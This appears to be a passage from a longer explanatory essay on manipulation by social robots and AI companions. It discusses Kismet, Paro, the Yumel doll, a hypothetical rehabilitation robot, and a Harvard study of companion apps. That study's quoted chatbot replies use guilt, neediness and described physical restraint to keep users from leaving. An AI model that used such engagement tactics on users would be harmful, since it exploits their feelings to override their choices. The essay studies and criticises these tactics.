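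This explanation excuses the robot but not the people who chose its expressions. A father who wakes his baby so that its crying will make guests leave is manipulating them, even though the baby isn't. The explanation also stops applying to children quite early. Breazeal paraphrases the linguist Michael Halliday, who observed that a very young child already uses his voice to order people about and get them to do things for him. Halliday dated the start of this to around the middle of the first year. People seldom blame a ten-month-old for it, so something else must excuse him.

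A ten-month-old who cries on purpose because he is hungry is drawing attention to a real need, which is a good reason to feed him, and he has no words to do it with. Kismet had no words either, but no one suffered when its social drive went unmet, and sleep would have brought the drive back into range. Breazeal was the one who needed people to play with the robot, which she hoped would one day learn from them. She could have put up a notice saying so, but the robot's sad face made her need look like the robot's own.

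Natural selection has shaped babies much as designers shaped Kismet, so the lack of a designer may not separate a baby from the robot. Breazeal writes that infants' responses and their mothers' have both "been selected for because they foster this kind of interaction". Babies cry as they do partly because crying brought adults to earlier babies. The cry therefore exists partly because of its influence, as Pepp and colleagues' intention-free test requires. It may also bypass rational decision-making, since a parent may get out of bed before she has decided to. If the baby isn't manipulating her, that is because she would have decided to get up anyway.

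No one designed a baby's cry, so no one can be asked to explain it, but that doesn't excuse Kismet, whose designer could explain why she gave it a sad face. Another difference is that parents have a stake in the child who wakes them. People respond tenderly to big eyes and a drooping mouth because babies have them, and Kismet drew on that response without being a baby, much as some orchids attract bees by resembling other bees. Unlike those orchids, Kismet gave its visitors something in return, since most of them enjoyed playing with it.

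### A thermostat with a face

A sceptic might object that this takes Kismet's drives too seriously. The software only kept a number within a range, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. A thermostat doesn't want the room to be warm, and it isn't manipulating the boiler when it switches it on.

A thermostat could have, instead of a wire to the boiler, a small face that starts shivering when the room falls below 18 degrees and doesn't stop until somebody turns up the heating. Its sensor, threshold and rule for comparing them would be the same as before, but it would work through people's feelings. If a guest turned up the heating because she felt sorry for it, someone other than the thermostat would have played on her sympathy. The objection is a good reason to doubt that Kismet was a manipulator, but it doesn't show that nobody manipulated Kismet's visitors.

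Regulating a quantity doesn't rule out wanting something. Animals' bodies regulate quantities too, and many animals surely want food and water. Kismet was a poor candidate for a manipulator because it had so little beyond this kind of regulation. It had no model of the people it influenced and no way to find out whether its expressions worked.

If visitors had found the sad face irritating and left sooner when they saw it, Kismet would have kept making it until Breazeal redesigned it. So the face's expected effect on people explains why Kismet had the expression, but only because Breazeal chose it for that effect. The expression appeared at lunchtime that day because the social drive was high.

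This is enough to make Kismet manipulative on the intention-free test. Kismet was given a sad face partly because of the face's influence on people, and if Breazeal is right that caregivers respond to the robot "instinctively", that influence doesn't depend much on their reasoning. But Pepp and colleagues, writing for Cardiff University, identified the Instagram algorithm as the manipulator because its engineer had not intended its effect, whereas Breazeal did intend Kismet's. Kismet can be called manipulative in the sense that a questionnaire can, but we can still want an explanation from its designer, as we would from the questionnaire's author.

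### A Kismet that learned what worked

Breazeal and Scassellati hoped that Kismet would one day learn how to get people to satisfy its drives. Imagine a version that could tell its visitors apart and learned something slightly different, which was how to keep each of them there for longest. Whenever someone turned to go, it would try out a face and record how many more seconds they stayed. After a few weeks it might have these averages for two regular visitors:

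| Kismet's face as the visitor turns to go | Extra seconds Anna stays | Extra seconds Ben stays |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | 90 | 20 |
| Excited, with waggling ears | 40 | 70 |
| Frightened | 150 | 10 |

From then on, this Kismet looks frightened when Anna gets up, and it waggles its ears when Ben does. The real Kismet would have looked sad both times.

Nothing in the room is frightening. The real Kismet's expressions reflected its drives, but this robot's expressions reflect only what has worked on Anna before, and she doesn't know that. The bar graphs would show only a mild shortage of company. Even Breazeal wouldn't know that the robot had found Anna's weakness unless she looked through the stored averages.

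| Account or test | The real Kismet | The imagined learning Kismet |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Mostly not manipulation, for adults in the laboratory | Manipulation, unless someone tells Anna what the robot has learned |
| Trickery | Mild manipulation by the designers | The fear is false, but perhaps nobody is trying to mislead her |
| Pressure | A weak case | A stronger case, since the robot settles on whatever is hardest for each visitor to resist |
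| Carelessness | Manipulation by the designers, in part | Manipulation by whoever chose seconds as the score |
| Intention-free test | Manipulative, because of what the designers chose | Manipulative, because of what the robot learned |

The trickery account has an odd result here. Anna is more badly mistaken than the visitor on her way to lunch, yet it is harder to find anyone who tricked her, because no one decided that Kismet should look frightened when she left. The carelessness account fits her case better, because whoever chose the score counted a second that Anna resented the same as one she enjoyed.

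Babies also learn which cries get a response, so learning can't be the whole problem. Breazeal and Scassellati describe how a mother and baby gradually come to use different cries for pain, fear and attention, and how some pairs develop a code of their own. The mother goes to see what is wrong and responds to it, so the cries presumably become a better guide to what the baby needs. Anna has nothing to check the frightened face against, and the longer this Kismet learns, the less she can infer about its drives from its face.

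What the robot is scored on also matters. A robot that learned only to satisfy its drives, as Breazeal and Scassellati intended, would gain nothing from keeping Anna once her company had brought its social drive back into range, whereas one scored on how many seconds she stayed would always gain from keeping her longer. Breazeal was also working on a scheme in which praise would put Kismet into a positive state and scolding into a negative one, so that it learned to do what pleased people. Anna could then scold it for looking frightened, but she would do so only if she disliked the expression, and she might find it touching.

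### The intentional-stance defence

We can predict what the real Kismet will do when the visitor gets up by tracing how its software responds to a rising social drive, which leads to a sad face and a search for people. We can also predict that Kismet will look for company because it wants some. The two predictions agree, but only the second method is much use to someone standing in front of the robot.

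The best defence of saying that Kismet wanted things is Dennett's intentional stance, which Breazeal borrowed. On this view, a robot has whatever desires we must attribute to it in order to predict it reliably. If this view is right, designers who got visitors to believe that Kismet wanted company would have given them a useful belief, and in that sense a true one.

The defence doesn't extend to sympathy or guilt. The women who scolded Kismet correctly expected a harsh voice to make it look sad. But their guilt was fitting only if the robot minded, and being able to predict its behaviour doesn't show that it did. Knowing what Kismet wants also doesn't give the visitor a reason to provide it. Someone could predict a fruit machine's lights and music quite well by treating it as if it wanted another coin, and still have no reason to put one in.

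The defence may also imply that Kismet manipulated people. If successful prediction is enough to give Kismet desires, it might be enough to give it intentions, including the intention to keep the visitor from her lunch. The designers would then not have deceived her about what Kismet wanted, but the robot would be a manipulator. However, predictions based on such an intention fail for the real Kismet. Someone who looked sad to bring people back would stop when nobody was there to see, or try something else if it never worked, but Kismet looked sad even in an empty room. Its ear-waggling seems more purposeful, since it began only when someone was standing too far away, but if that failed, Kismet just repeated it.

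The best way to predict what the learning version will do is to assume it is trying to keep Anna there. Someone who assumed this would correctly expect it to drop the frightened face once the face stopped fooling her. On the view Breazeal used to defend saying that Kismet wants things, this imagined robot intends to keep Anna from leaving.

### Whom the visitor could complain to

If the visitor scolded Kismet because she resented losing ten minutes of her lunch break, it would only look sad again. The women in the study looked at the experimenter when they felt guilty, which suggests they understood that the experimenter was responsible, rather than the robot.

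Breazeal is responsible for Kismet's face, since she chose it for its effect and foresaw that people might bond with such robots. In her favour, she published what she was doing and warned other designers against raising false expectations. She also had motives beyond science. In her thesis, she calls Kismet an artistic endeavour and her masterpiece, and says it is remarkable partly "because of how it makes you feel". Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* quotes her as saying the ultimate milestone would be "a robot that can be your friend". Someone with that ambition wants visitors to care about the robot, but has no particular reason to want them to stay after they have had enough.

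The laboratory is answerable for the visits because its staff decided who came, how long they stayed and what they heard about the robot beforehand. In their Cardiff University piece, Pepp and colleagues ask companies to take precautions, and it is fair to ask the same of a laboratory that invites the public in. These precautions matter most with visitors who can't easily work out what the robot is doing, such as the children who came in 2001. The Office of Naval Research and DARPA, an American military research agency, helped to fund Kismet, but nothing in Breazeal's thesis suggests that either gained from longer visits.

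The visitor's complaint would be a small one anyway. She had chosen to see a robot that made faces, much as someone who buys a ticket to a play agrees to let it affect her feelings. The visits that Breazeal and Turkle describe were short, and Kismet stayed behind when they ended. This limited the harm, but a brief and harmless manipulation would still be manipulation. The upper limit on contact did not protect her, because she was sitting quietly.

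It probably mattered more that nobody was selling anything. Breazeal wanted exchanges to last long enough for a robot to learn from them, but no one's income depended on whether the visitor stayed. A company that rented out the same robot by the minute would have had a reason to keep adjusting its face and measuring how long customers stayed. Its engineers could eventually have arrived at the frightened face that worked on Anna, without building a robot that learned anything.

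## Care robots that hold attention for the user's own good

A care home may want a resident to spend longer with a robot for her own sake, because she would otherwise spend the afternoon doing nothing. The best-known robot for this purpose is Paro, which is white, furry and shaped like a baby harp seal. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology modelled it on therapy animals, and care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia.

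Paro is 57 centimetres long and weighs about as much as a newborn baby. Its sensors detect touch and sound, so when someone strokes or talks to it, it moves its head and flippers, blinks, and makes noises like a real seal pup's. The review *Increasing efficiency and well-being* describes a basic model of emotions that lets Paro display states such as happiness, anger or sleepiness. Paro also learns the name people give it. Its gestures and sounds become more affectionate the more people use it, according to Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*.

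In dementia care, engagement is one goal of treatment. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) filmed hundreds of care-home residents and found that, when left to themselves, they mostly sat, wandered, lay down or slept (*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*). Many people with dementia also become agitated or distressed, and doctors often treat this first with psychotropic drugs, which have known side effects and uncertain benefits. Live animals can help, but some residents fear them and someone has to look after them. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* notes that most Australian care homes don't allow residents to keep pets.

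Fifteen minutes spent stroking a robot seal and talking to it may be worthwhile even if nothing else improves. But people can also be absorbed in something that upsets them, so attention alone is weak evidence that a treatment is helping.

### What the robot added to a toy

Moyle and colleagues ran what was then the largest trial of the robotic seal Paro, with 415 residents of 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. They randomly assigned the homes to three groups. In nine homes, residents had Paro for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten others, they had the same seal with its robotic features disabled, which made it a plush toy. The remaining nine homes continued their usual care. A research assistant handed over each seal with a set introduction and then let the resident do as they liked with it, so the results don't depend on a lively helper.

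Researchers coded videos for how long residents looked at the seal, talked to it, or showed pleasure or agitation. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire about the residents' agitation. Effect sizes in this table are in standard deviations, and the researchers call 0.2 small and 0.6 medium.

| Outcome after ten weeks | Paro compared with the switched-off seal | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
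| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | No seal to look at |
| Talking to the seal | More (0.29) | No seal to talk to |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | More (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Less (0.12) |
| Agitation as staff rated it | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The electronics clearly increased the attention residents paid to Paro. Residents with the working robot showed more pleasure than those with the toy in the first week, but by the fifth week the difference was no longer statistically significant. A home therefore can't point to the extra time residents spend looking at Paro as proof that they feel better than they would with a stuffed animal. But the result doesn't prove that the toy is just as good for people's mood, and many staff left the questionnaire incomplete or blank. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be enough when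 money is short.

The Paro group also showed more anger than residents under usual care in the first and fifth weeks. A few residents accounted for most of it. Some were angry because Paro had interrupted what they were doing, some because other people kept handling it, and some because somebody had taken it away.

A more recent review, Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026), covered 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants. Of the seven kinds of outcome it examined, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and aggression, showed a statistically significant improvement. That result lost significance in five of six reanalyses, each leaving out one trial. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use. But their review mixes Paro with humanoid robots and older people with children, so a benefit for some groups may not show in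 its averages.

Inoue and colleagues compared one-hour Paro sessions held once a week with sessions held three times a week, over a month in six Japanese group homes. Symptoms didn't improve significantly more in residents who had more sessions, but the burden staff reported fell. The pandemic ended the trial early, with 85 residents instead of the planned 147. No group went without Paro, the two groups started from quite different scores, and the staff who gave the ratings presumably knew how often the sessions took place. One of the researchers works at the institute that developed Paro.

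Smaller studies report more favorable results. Ohno, Zeid and Hung (2025), in *A Seal That Heals*, followed ten residents of a Canadian home through group sessions and report that Paro delighted them. There is no reason to doubt this, but the study wasn't designed to show whether a toy, or just a group session with attentive staff, would have delighted them as much.

### Comfort from something that cannot care

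Some philosophers think that a robot like Paro would be wrong even if it worked well. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, summarise an argument by Robert and Linda Sparrow that rests on three claims:

- People want someone to care about them.
- A robot can't care about anyone.
- People have a moral duty to see the world accurately.

The Sparrows conclude that a care robot can make someone feel cared for only by deluding her. Amanda and Noel Sharkey add that old people lose dignity when they treat robotic babies or animals as if they were alive.

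The delusion does occur in practice. In *Friends by Design* (2008), Sullins reports that some people with dementia have trouble realising that Paro is a machine.

The Sparrows could accept that the comfort is real even if the seal's affection isn't, since they object to how the comfort comes about. A stronger objection to their argument is that Paro needn't make anyone feel cared for. A resident with a seal pup on her lap may mostly enjoy looking after something, or just like the feel of the fur. If she knows it is a robot, she is no more deluded than a child with a doll. The duty to see the world accurately is also hard to apply to someone whose illness prevents her from doing so. It makes more sense to say that the people around her have a duty not to mislead her.

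A second reply is that her carers can keep that duty because nobody has to tell her anything false. In the Japanese group homes, staff put the robot on a table and said "PARO is here" and "Please play with PARO", which was honest. But people can mislead each other without stating a falsehood, and PARO's makers gave it the cry and eyes of a seal pup so that people would respond to it as they do to a real one. If a resident asks whether it is alive, a care worker who changes the subject is relying on the resident's mistake.

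The philosopher John Danaher thinks this kind of deception is fairly mild. As Berzuk and colleagues explain, he separates robots that seem to have a capacity they lack, as Paro does when it seems fond of people, from robots that hide a capacity they have. He calls the hiding betrayal, because people let their guard down around, say, a robot that closes its eyes while filming through another camera. Berzuk and colleagues object that robots like Paro can also lead people into bad decisions, because people trust them to do things they can't. A resident might assume that Paro would fetch help if she fell.

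Others compare care robots to professional carers. We want a nurse to be gentle whether or not she feels tender, so perhaps we shouldn't demand feelings from a robot. However, a nurse who feels no tenderness can still notice that a patient has stopped eating, and a robot may not.

The most practical reply is that the alternative to the robot is often no company at all. Sullins observes that many old people in institutions prefer Paro to television or monotony. Moyle and colleagues recommend it for times when staff are inevitably busy, but say it shouldn't replace staff time. The strength of this reply depends on why the staff are busy. If a manager cuts the evening shift because Paro keeps residents quiet, he can't then use the lack of evening staff to justify Paro.

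None of these replies shows that every resident should have a robot companion. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, note that some older people find it infantilising to have one imposed on them. The Sharkeys' worry about dignity is right for these people, and that worry has little to do with whether they believe the robot is alive.

### Whether a benefit removes the manipulation

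Margaret, a fictional 86-year-old care home resident with dementia, gets up at four every afternoon and tries to leave because she thinks she must fetch her children from school, though they are in their sixties. When a care worker explains this, Margaret is distressed, but ten minutes later she has forgotten and is back at the door. One day the care worker puts the robot seal Paro on her lap. It turns towards her voice and coos, and she strokes it until tea.

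Andriella and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them in ways that mainly serve the aims of the system or its designers, rather than the interests those people would endorse on reflection. By this definition, the care worker didn't manipulate Margaret if she would have wanted a calm afternoon. They also say that manipulation isn't always unethical, because influence may be acceptable when it serves a person's own goals, is transparent and leaves them room to refuse. But influence that serves a person's own goals would hardly meet their definition of manipulation.

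Most of the accounts discussed earlier don't make an exception for influence that benefits the person. On the hidden-influence account, influence can be manipulation even when it does someone good, as with the articles about calories, and Margaret can hardly notice what the seal is doing to her. On the trickery account, the answer depends on what the care worker was trying to make Margaret believe. She tricked Margaret if she said that the pup had lost its mother and needed her, but not if she only hoped that Margaret would enjoy holding it. On the carelessness account, the care worker is probably a manipulator either way, because she would have switched on the television if that had worked better.

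The definition of manipulation probably shouldn't depend on whether the person benefits. Suppose a later study found that afternoons with Paro made residents sleep badly. The home would have a good reason to stop, but the finding wouldn't change how the seal got Margaret to sit down. If its method wasn't manipulative when everyone thought it was good for her, it would be odd to say that the study's results made it manipulative. The benefit is better understood as a justification, just as keeping a drunk friend from driving justifies sulking until he gives up his car keys.

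It looks fairly strong as a justification here. The care worker has already tried telling Margaret the truth, which upset her and didn't last, and Margaret can push the seal off her lap. But a justification has to cover the particular method used. If the switched-off seal would have settled her just as well, which Moyle's results leave possible, then calming her justifies giving her a furry seal to hold but doesn't justify making it coo.

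It also matters who benefits. The clearest benefit Inoue and colleagues found was to the staff. They cite evidence that overburdened carers make residents more anxious and restless, so a lighter burden may well help Margaret too. But in a home that only wanted quiet afternoons, the staff measurements would be the same whether she was contented or merely subdued.

Residents may also come to depend on a robot that isn't always there. Andriella and colleagues mention a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robot seal, and they treat this as a loss of autonomy. That may be too gloomy, since plenty of people sleep badly without a particular pillow. But the dependence becomes serious if the home has one Paro for twenty people, or if the trial that supplied it ends.

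### The doll that asked for presents

Yumel was a baby boy doll that the toy company Tomy and a bedding manufacturer sold to older people in Japan as a "healing partner". Sullins describes it as barely a robot. It moved its eyes and played from a stock of 1,200 recorded phrases without moving its mouth. Owners took it to bed, where it sang lullabies and woke them at a set time. It also occasionally begged them to buy it presents and new clothes, which Tomy sold.

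If an elderly widower sleeps better with Yumel beside him, that may justify the lullabies, but it doesn't justify the begging. He would have slept just as well if Tomy had removed the begging phrases. Paro's cooing is at least part of the activity that is supposed to help Margaret, whereas Yumel's requests use the affection built up by the lullabies to sell the widower something.

Yumel begged for a new outfit that it had no use for, and buying one met only Tomy's need for sales. Kismet's sad face at least reflected its social drive. On the pressure account of manipulation, Yumel's begging was mild nagging. On the trickery account, whether it was manipulative depends on whether Tomy hoped the owner would feel that he was disappointing someone.

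He may have fully understood all this. People buy clothes for dolls and dogs, and a man who buys Yumel a hat because its requests amuse him has lost only the price of the hat. But Tomy sold the doll to lonely people for comfort at bedtime, and the owners who took it most seriously would have found its requests hardest to refuse.

Sullins isn't against such machines, and thinks people may even befriend some of them. The first of his two main rules for designers is to keep a robot's simulated emotions "iconic or cartoonish", so that even an unsophisticated user can tell they are artificial. He adapts this from the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea of the uncanny valley, which holds that people like robots more as they become more humanlike until, just short of a convincing human, they seem eerie. Mori advised designers to stop well before that point. Sullins is cautious about emotion for a different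 reason, because he worries that simulated feelings will work on people too well.

The second rule is that robots should add to people's social lives and never replace human company, or real pets, wholesale.

Paro does badly on the first rule if some of the people it is meant for can't tell that it is a machine. Yumel, with its motionless mouth, does rather well, but it still begged for presents. Kismet also looked like a cartoon, but several of the women who scolded it felt guilty. Keeping emotions cartoonish protects people from mistaking a robot for a living thing, but they can still respond to a plea they know is artificial.

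The second rule would have done more to address Paro's risks, although a designer can't enforce it alone. Whether the seal brings residents together depends on where the home puts it, such as on a shared table or in a bedroom. In Moyle's trial, residents with the working robot didn't use it to engage with other people significantly more than residents with the toy did, but the sessions were individual, which would make any such difference harder to detect. Ohno and colleagues report social benefits from the group sessions in Canada, but again with no comparison group.

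### Consent from people who know how the robot works

If manipulating someone for her own benefit needs a justification, the best one would be her consent. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that people can give informed consent to social robots, even when they know how the robots work.

Doctors and researchers must get a person's informed consent before they do something risky or technical to her. She must understand the facts and be free to decide. Berzuk and colleagues think that social robots interfere with both understanding and freedom. A robot with a face triggers responses that people evolved for dealing with living things, and an explanation may not stop those responses, as with the children who controlled Cog.

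Their most striking evidence is an experiment in which a robot gave people a series of tedious tasks, after the researchers had told them they could quit at any time. When people tried to quit, the robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed, though many protested. Some thought the robot was broken, and some said they went along with it because a machine wouldn't understand an objection. In another experiment, people helped a robot for nearly 30 per cent longer when it used a script matched to their cultural background.

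Berzuk and colleagues compare the makers of such robots to bars. A bar profits from selling drinks that impair its customers' judgment about having another, so the law requires it to look after them. They think robot designers, likewise, shouldn't be able to put a warning on a robot and leave the rest to the buyer. In their view, designers should disclose what about the robot is pretence and try to limit it to things that don't affect a person's decision to use the robot.

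The conclusion about bars and designers seems right, but the argument about consent goes too far if it implies that knowledge is useless. People at a horror film are frightened even though they know it isn't real. They have still consented, because they knew it would frighten them and they can walk out. They needed to know about the effect, which an explanation of how films are made wouldn't have told them. A useful consent form for a social robot would likewise describe its effect, with something like "you may find it hard to stop when it asks you to go on".

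The comparison with films is weaker when someone uses a robot for months. The resident who wouldn't sleep without Paro could hardly have foreseen that attachment on the first afternoon, so consent given at the start covers less as the attachment grows. Someone would have to ask for consent again, and by then the resident wouldn't want to lose the robot.

Someone else often consents to the robot on behalf of a person with dementia. In the Japanese trial, relatives signed the forms. Staff also consulted the residents where they could, checked each day that they were willing, and left out those who showed an aversion to the seal. In Australia, Moyle's researchers asked for a resident's spoken agreement before every session. This agreement matters because residents can say they dislike the seal without understanding it. But Margaret can't consent to an influence she doesn't know about by saying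 yes to Paro, and her daughter's signature doesn't make her aware of it.

### The exercises a robot might leave out

Robots increasingly adjust to individual users. Andriella and colleagues call this personalisation when a robot models one person's preferences, abilities and habits and changes its behaviour to suit. They warn that in therapy or rehabilitation, such a robot might stick to what a patient finds comfortable and avoid harder exercises that he needs, because they lower his engagement. They don't report a robot that has done this.

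Tom, another invented patient, is recovering from a hip operation, and a robot leads him through one exercise a day at home. He can do seated leg raises, which he quite likes, or practise standing up from a chair without using his hands, which tires him and leaves him sore.

| Exercise | Minutes Tom keeps going | Points gained on a strength test |
|---|---|---|
| Seated leg raises | 20 | 1 |
| Standing up from a chair | 12 | 4 |

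Suppose also that if the robot gives him the standing exercise two days running, he loses heart and leaves the robot switched off for the rest of the week. Here are three ways to plan six days:

| Plan | Total minutes | Total points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Leg raises every day | 120 | 6 |
| The two exercises on alternate days | 96 | 15 |
| Standing up every day, until he gives up | 24 | 8 |

The last plan shows why rehabilitation robots must take engagement into account. Tom would quit after two days of a programme that ignored what he could bear. But software that maximised his minutes would choose leg raises every day, and he would gain less strength than under either of the other plans. Alternating the exercises reduces his engagement by 24 minutes but gives him nine extra points.

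The problem wouldn't be visible in the robot's records, which would show a patient who never missed a session and rarely stopped early. Since the robot had stopped offering the standing exercise, it would also collect no evidence that he was now strong enough to find it easier. Andriella and colleagues point out that a system can't detect this kind of failure with the same measure that causes it. Somebody has to check the results against what the patient was trying to achieve.

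The robot's makers may be manipulating Tom even though it gives him what he likes and never presses him. He thinks it is choosing exercises to get him walking again. If they let him think so while they score it on minutes of use, they leave him with a false belief that keeps him using it. Andriella and colleagues add that people question a robot least when it has a role like therapist or carer, which is where mistaken trust can harm them most. Tom would probably object if the robot told him each morning that it had picked the exercise he was likely to continue for longest.

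Their remedies are mostly things a good physiotherapist would do. The robot can score the patient's progress towards his goals and show it to him. It can occasionally try a harder exercise instead of assuming his preferences are the same as last month. It should explain its recommendations, let him choose something else, and let a therapist inspect and correct its model of him. They also say that designers should restrict emotional appeals unless the user or someone responsible for him has explicitly allowed them.

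A designer might make such an appeal for Tom's own good, by having the robot look disappointed whenever he chose leg raises. This might well get him out of the chair more often, but it would be harder to justify than the seal on Margaret's lap, because Tom can understand why the painful exercise matters and remember the reason the next day.

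## Companion apps and robots that object when the user leaves

Kismet could only look sad when a visitor got up to leave, but a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant, can object in words. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that two of these apps, Replika and Chai, have millions of active users, and that in an earlier study about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

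On three companion apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before they stopped chatting, and they were more likely to do so after a long conversation. A goodbye gives the software one more chance to reply before the user leaves, which it wouldn't have if the user simply closed a web page.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They audited real apps, then ran experiments with a chatbot they had built. They released the work as a working paper in 2025, and Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) summarises a later version.

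### What six apps replied to a goodbye

The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. The researchers held 200 short conversations on each app, starting afresh each time so that the chatbot wouldn't remember the previous conversation. After the chatbot answered four messages, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", picked at random from a prepared list, and saved the reply. Two people separately judged whether each reply used any of six tactics, and they nearly always agreed.

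| Tactic | Example | Share of the manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% |
| Implying that the user's departure hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
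| Hinting at something the user will miss | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Describing physical restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave", followed by "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic.

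PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59 per cent of its replies and Talkie in 57 per cent. The figures were 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness, used none of them in 200 replies. The researchers' average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to about 31 per cent.

De Freitas and his co-authors supplied the goodbyes in the 1,200 exchanges they describe as "real farewells", so only the chatbots' replies were real. Each chatbot had exchanged only four messages with the user before the goodbye. The pleas to stay therefore look more like something the software does routinely than a response to a long friendship. The short exchanges also mean the audit can't show how the apps treat someone who has said goodnight to the same companion every evening for a year.

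The audit may also count as manipulative some replies that users would have enjoyed. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and people use such characters for role-play. Someone who talks to a possessive vampire may be pleased when he blocks the door. But role-play could hardly excuse a companion sold as a supportive friend, and the most common tactics in the audit don't depend on a fictional story.

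### Saying goodbye to Jessie

The audit shows what the apps write, but not whether those messages keep people chatting. To test this, the researchers recruited 1,161 people through an online panel in May 2025 and paid each of them $3 to chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to talk like a companion app. A pop-up then told participants that their minimum time was over and that they would now say goodbye. They did so by choosing one of three prepared messages.

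The researchers had randomly assigned people to six groups. One group got a plain goodbye, in which Jessie wished them a calm and peaceful day. The other five groups each got one of the first five examples in the table above. A button for ending the conversation then appeared, and participants could press it or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent | Average words written |
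|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2 |
| "One more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 17 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 16 |
| "I didn't even get an answer" | 55 | 1.46 | 14 |
| "Leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 11 |
| "I need you" | 42 | 0.93 | 10 |

All five lines significantly increased every measure compared with the plain goodbye. The effect on time spent ranged from 0.38 standard deviations for "I need you" to 1.02 for "one more thing".

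News reports tend to quote a 14-fold increase in engagement. That figure refers to the number of messages, and it is so large because people who got a plain goodbye sent hardly any. The largest gain in time was about 80 seconds. That is a small loss for one person on one evening, but across millions of users it would give an app a lot of extra use.

This experiment doesn't fully support the researchers' claim that the tactics kept people past the point at which they intended to leave. The participants hadn't decided to leave Jessie, since a pop-up had told them to say goodbye. They were also doing a paid task, and some may have thought that the researchers wanted them to answer. The researchers paid 17 cents for each extra minute but kept this secret until afterwards so that nobody would stay for the money. The same conditions applied to the people who got the plain goodbye, so the differences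 between the groups are still good evidence that the tactics kept people chatting longer.

In a second experiment, 1,160 people chosen to represent US adults talked to Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes. Jessie then gave them either the plain goodbye or the "one more thing" hint. The hint worked about as well after the short conversation as after the long one, so it doesn't seem to need much of a bond. But nobody is very attached to a chatbot after 15 minutes, so the comparison doesn't show what a real bond would add.

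### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

After the conversation, participants in the first experiment rated how curious, guilty and angry they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis to test whether a reply increased a feeling, and whether people who had more of that feeling then stayed longer or wrote more. If both are true, the feeling may explain part of the reply's effect.

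Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after "one more thing", on all three measures of engagement. It had the opposite effect with "I need you", perhaps because the neediness put people off. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, so people seem to have told Jessie off and then left. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the effects.

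The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each tactic. In three quarters of them, participants repeated that they were leaving. Everyone in the "one more thing" group showed curiosity, often by asking what it was. About a third of those whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" objected, but one participant in that group politely offered to come back after eight o'clock. Another person told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

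Of these participants, 43 per cent answered politely across the five tactics, and more than half did after "I need you". One participant kept reassuring Jessie after she asked whether she mattered to them at all. The questionnaire didn't measure politeness, so the mediation analysis couldn't test for it. Someone can feel no guilt about leaving a chatbot and still find it rude to leave without answering its question, much as the people in Reeves and Nass's experiments were polite to computers.

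The result for enjoyment bears most directly on the charge of manipulation. In the second experiment, the line "one more thing" kept people talking, but they expected to enjoy going on about as much as people who read the plain goodbye. The averages were 57 out of 100 with the line and 58 without it after the long conversation, and 58 and 56 after the short one. Curiosity rose from about 50 to 68. The physics teacher's pupils, by contrast, stay because her lesson is worth staying for, and a better conversation would keep people longer with Jessie for the same reason.

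This evidence has two weaknesses. People reported whether they had expected the rest of the conversation to be fun, so their answers don't show whether it was. They also answered after they had finished, when someone who had stayed for five minutes might well conclude that she must have been curious.

Curiosity is also a good reason to stay if there is something to find out. If your friend stops you at the door because she has remembered some news about your sister, you may stay without expecting to enjoy it, and she hasn't manipulated you. But Jessie had no news, because the researchers had written the line in advance and GPT-4 had to come up with the "one more thing" after the participant asked.

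### What a company risks by begging

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read about an imaginary app called Companiona. They saw a user say goodbye and the app reply, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table compares each tactic with a neutral goodbye, using these ratings and the extra time from the first experiment.

| Reply | Extra seconds with Jessie | Change in the wish to quit Companiona |
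|---|---|---|
| "One more thing" | 82 | −3 (not significant) |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 47 | +28 |
| "I didn't even get an answer" | 39 | +15 |
| "Leaving already?" | 27 | +2 (not significant) |
| "I need you" | 26 | +24 |

People were also more willing to warn others about the app after the three replies that made them want to quit. When asked whether the company deserved to be sued, they gave an average rating of 17 after both the neutral goodbye and "One more thing", 31 after "I need you" and 37 after the grabbed arm.

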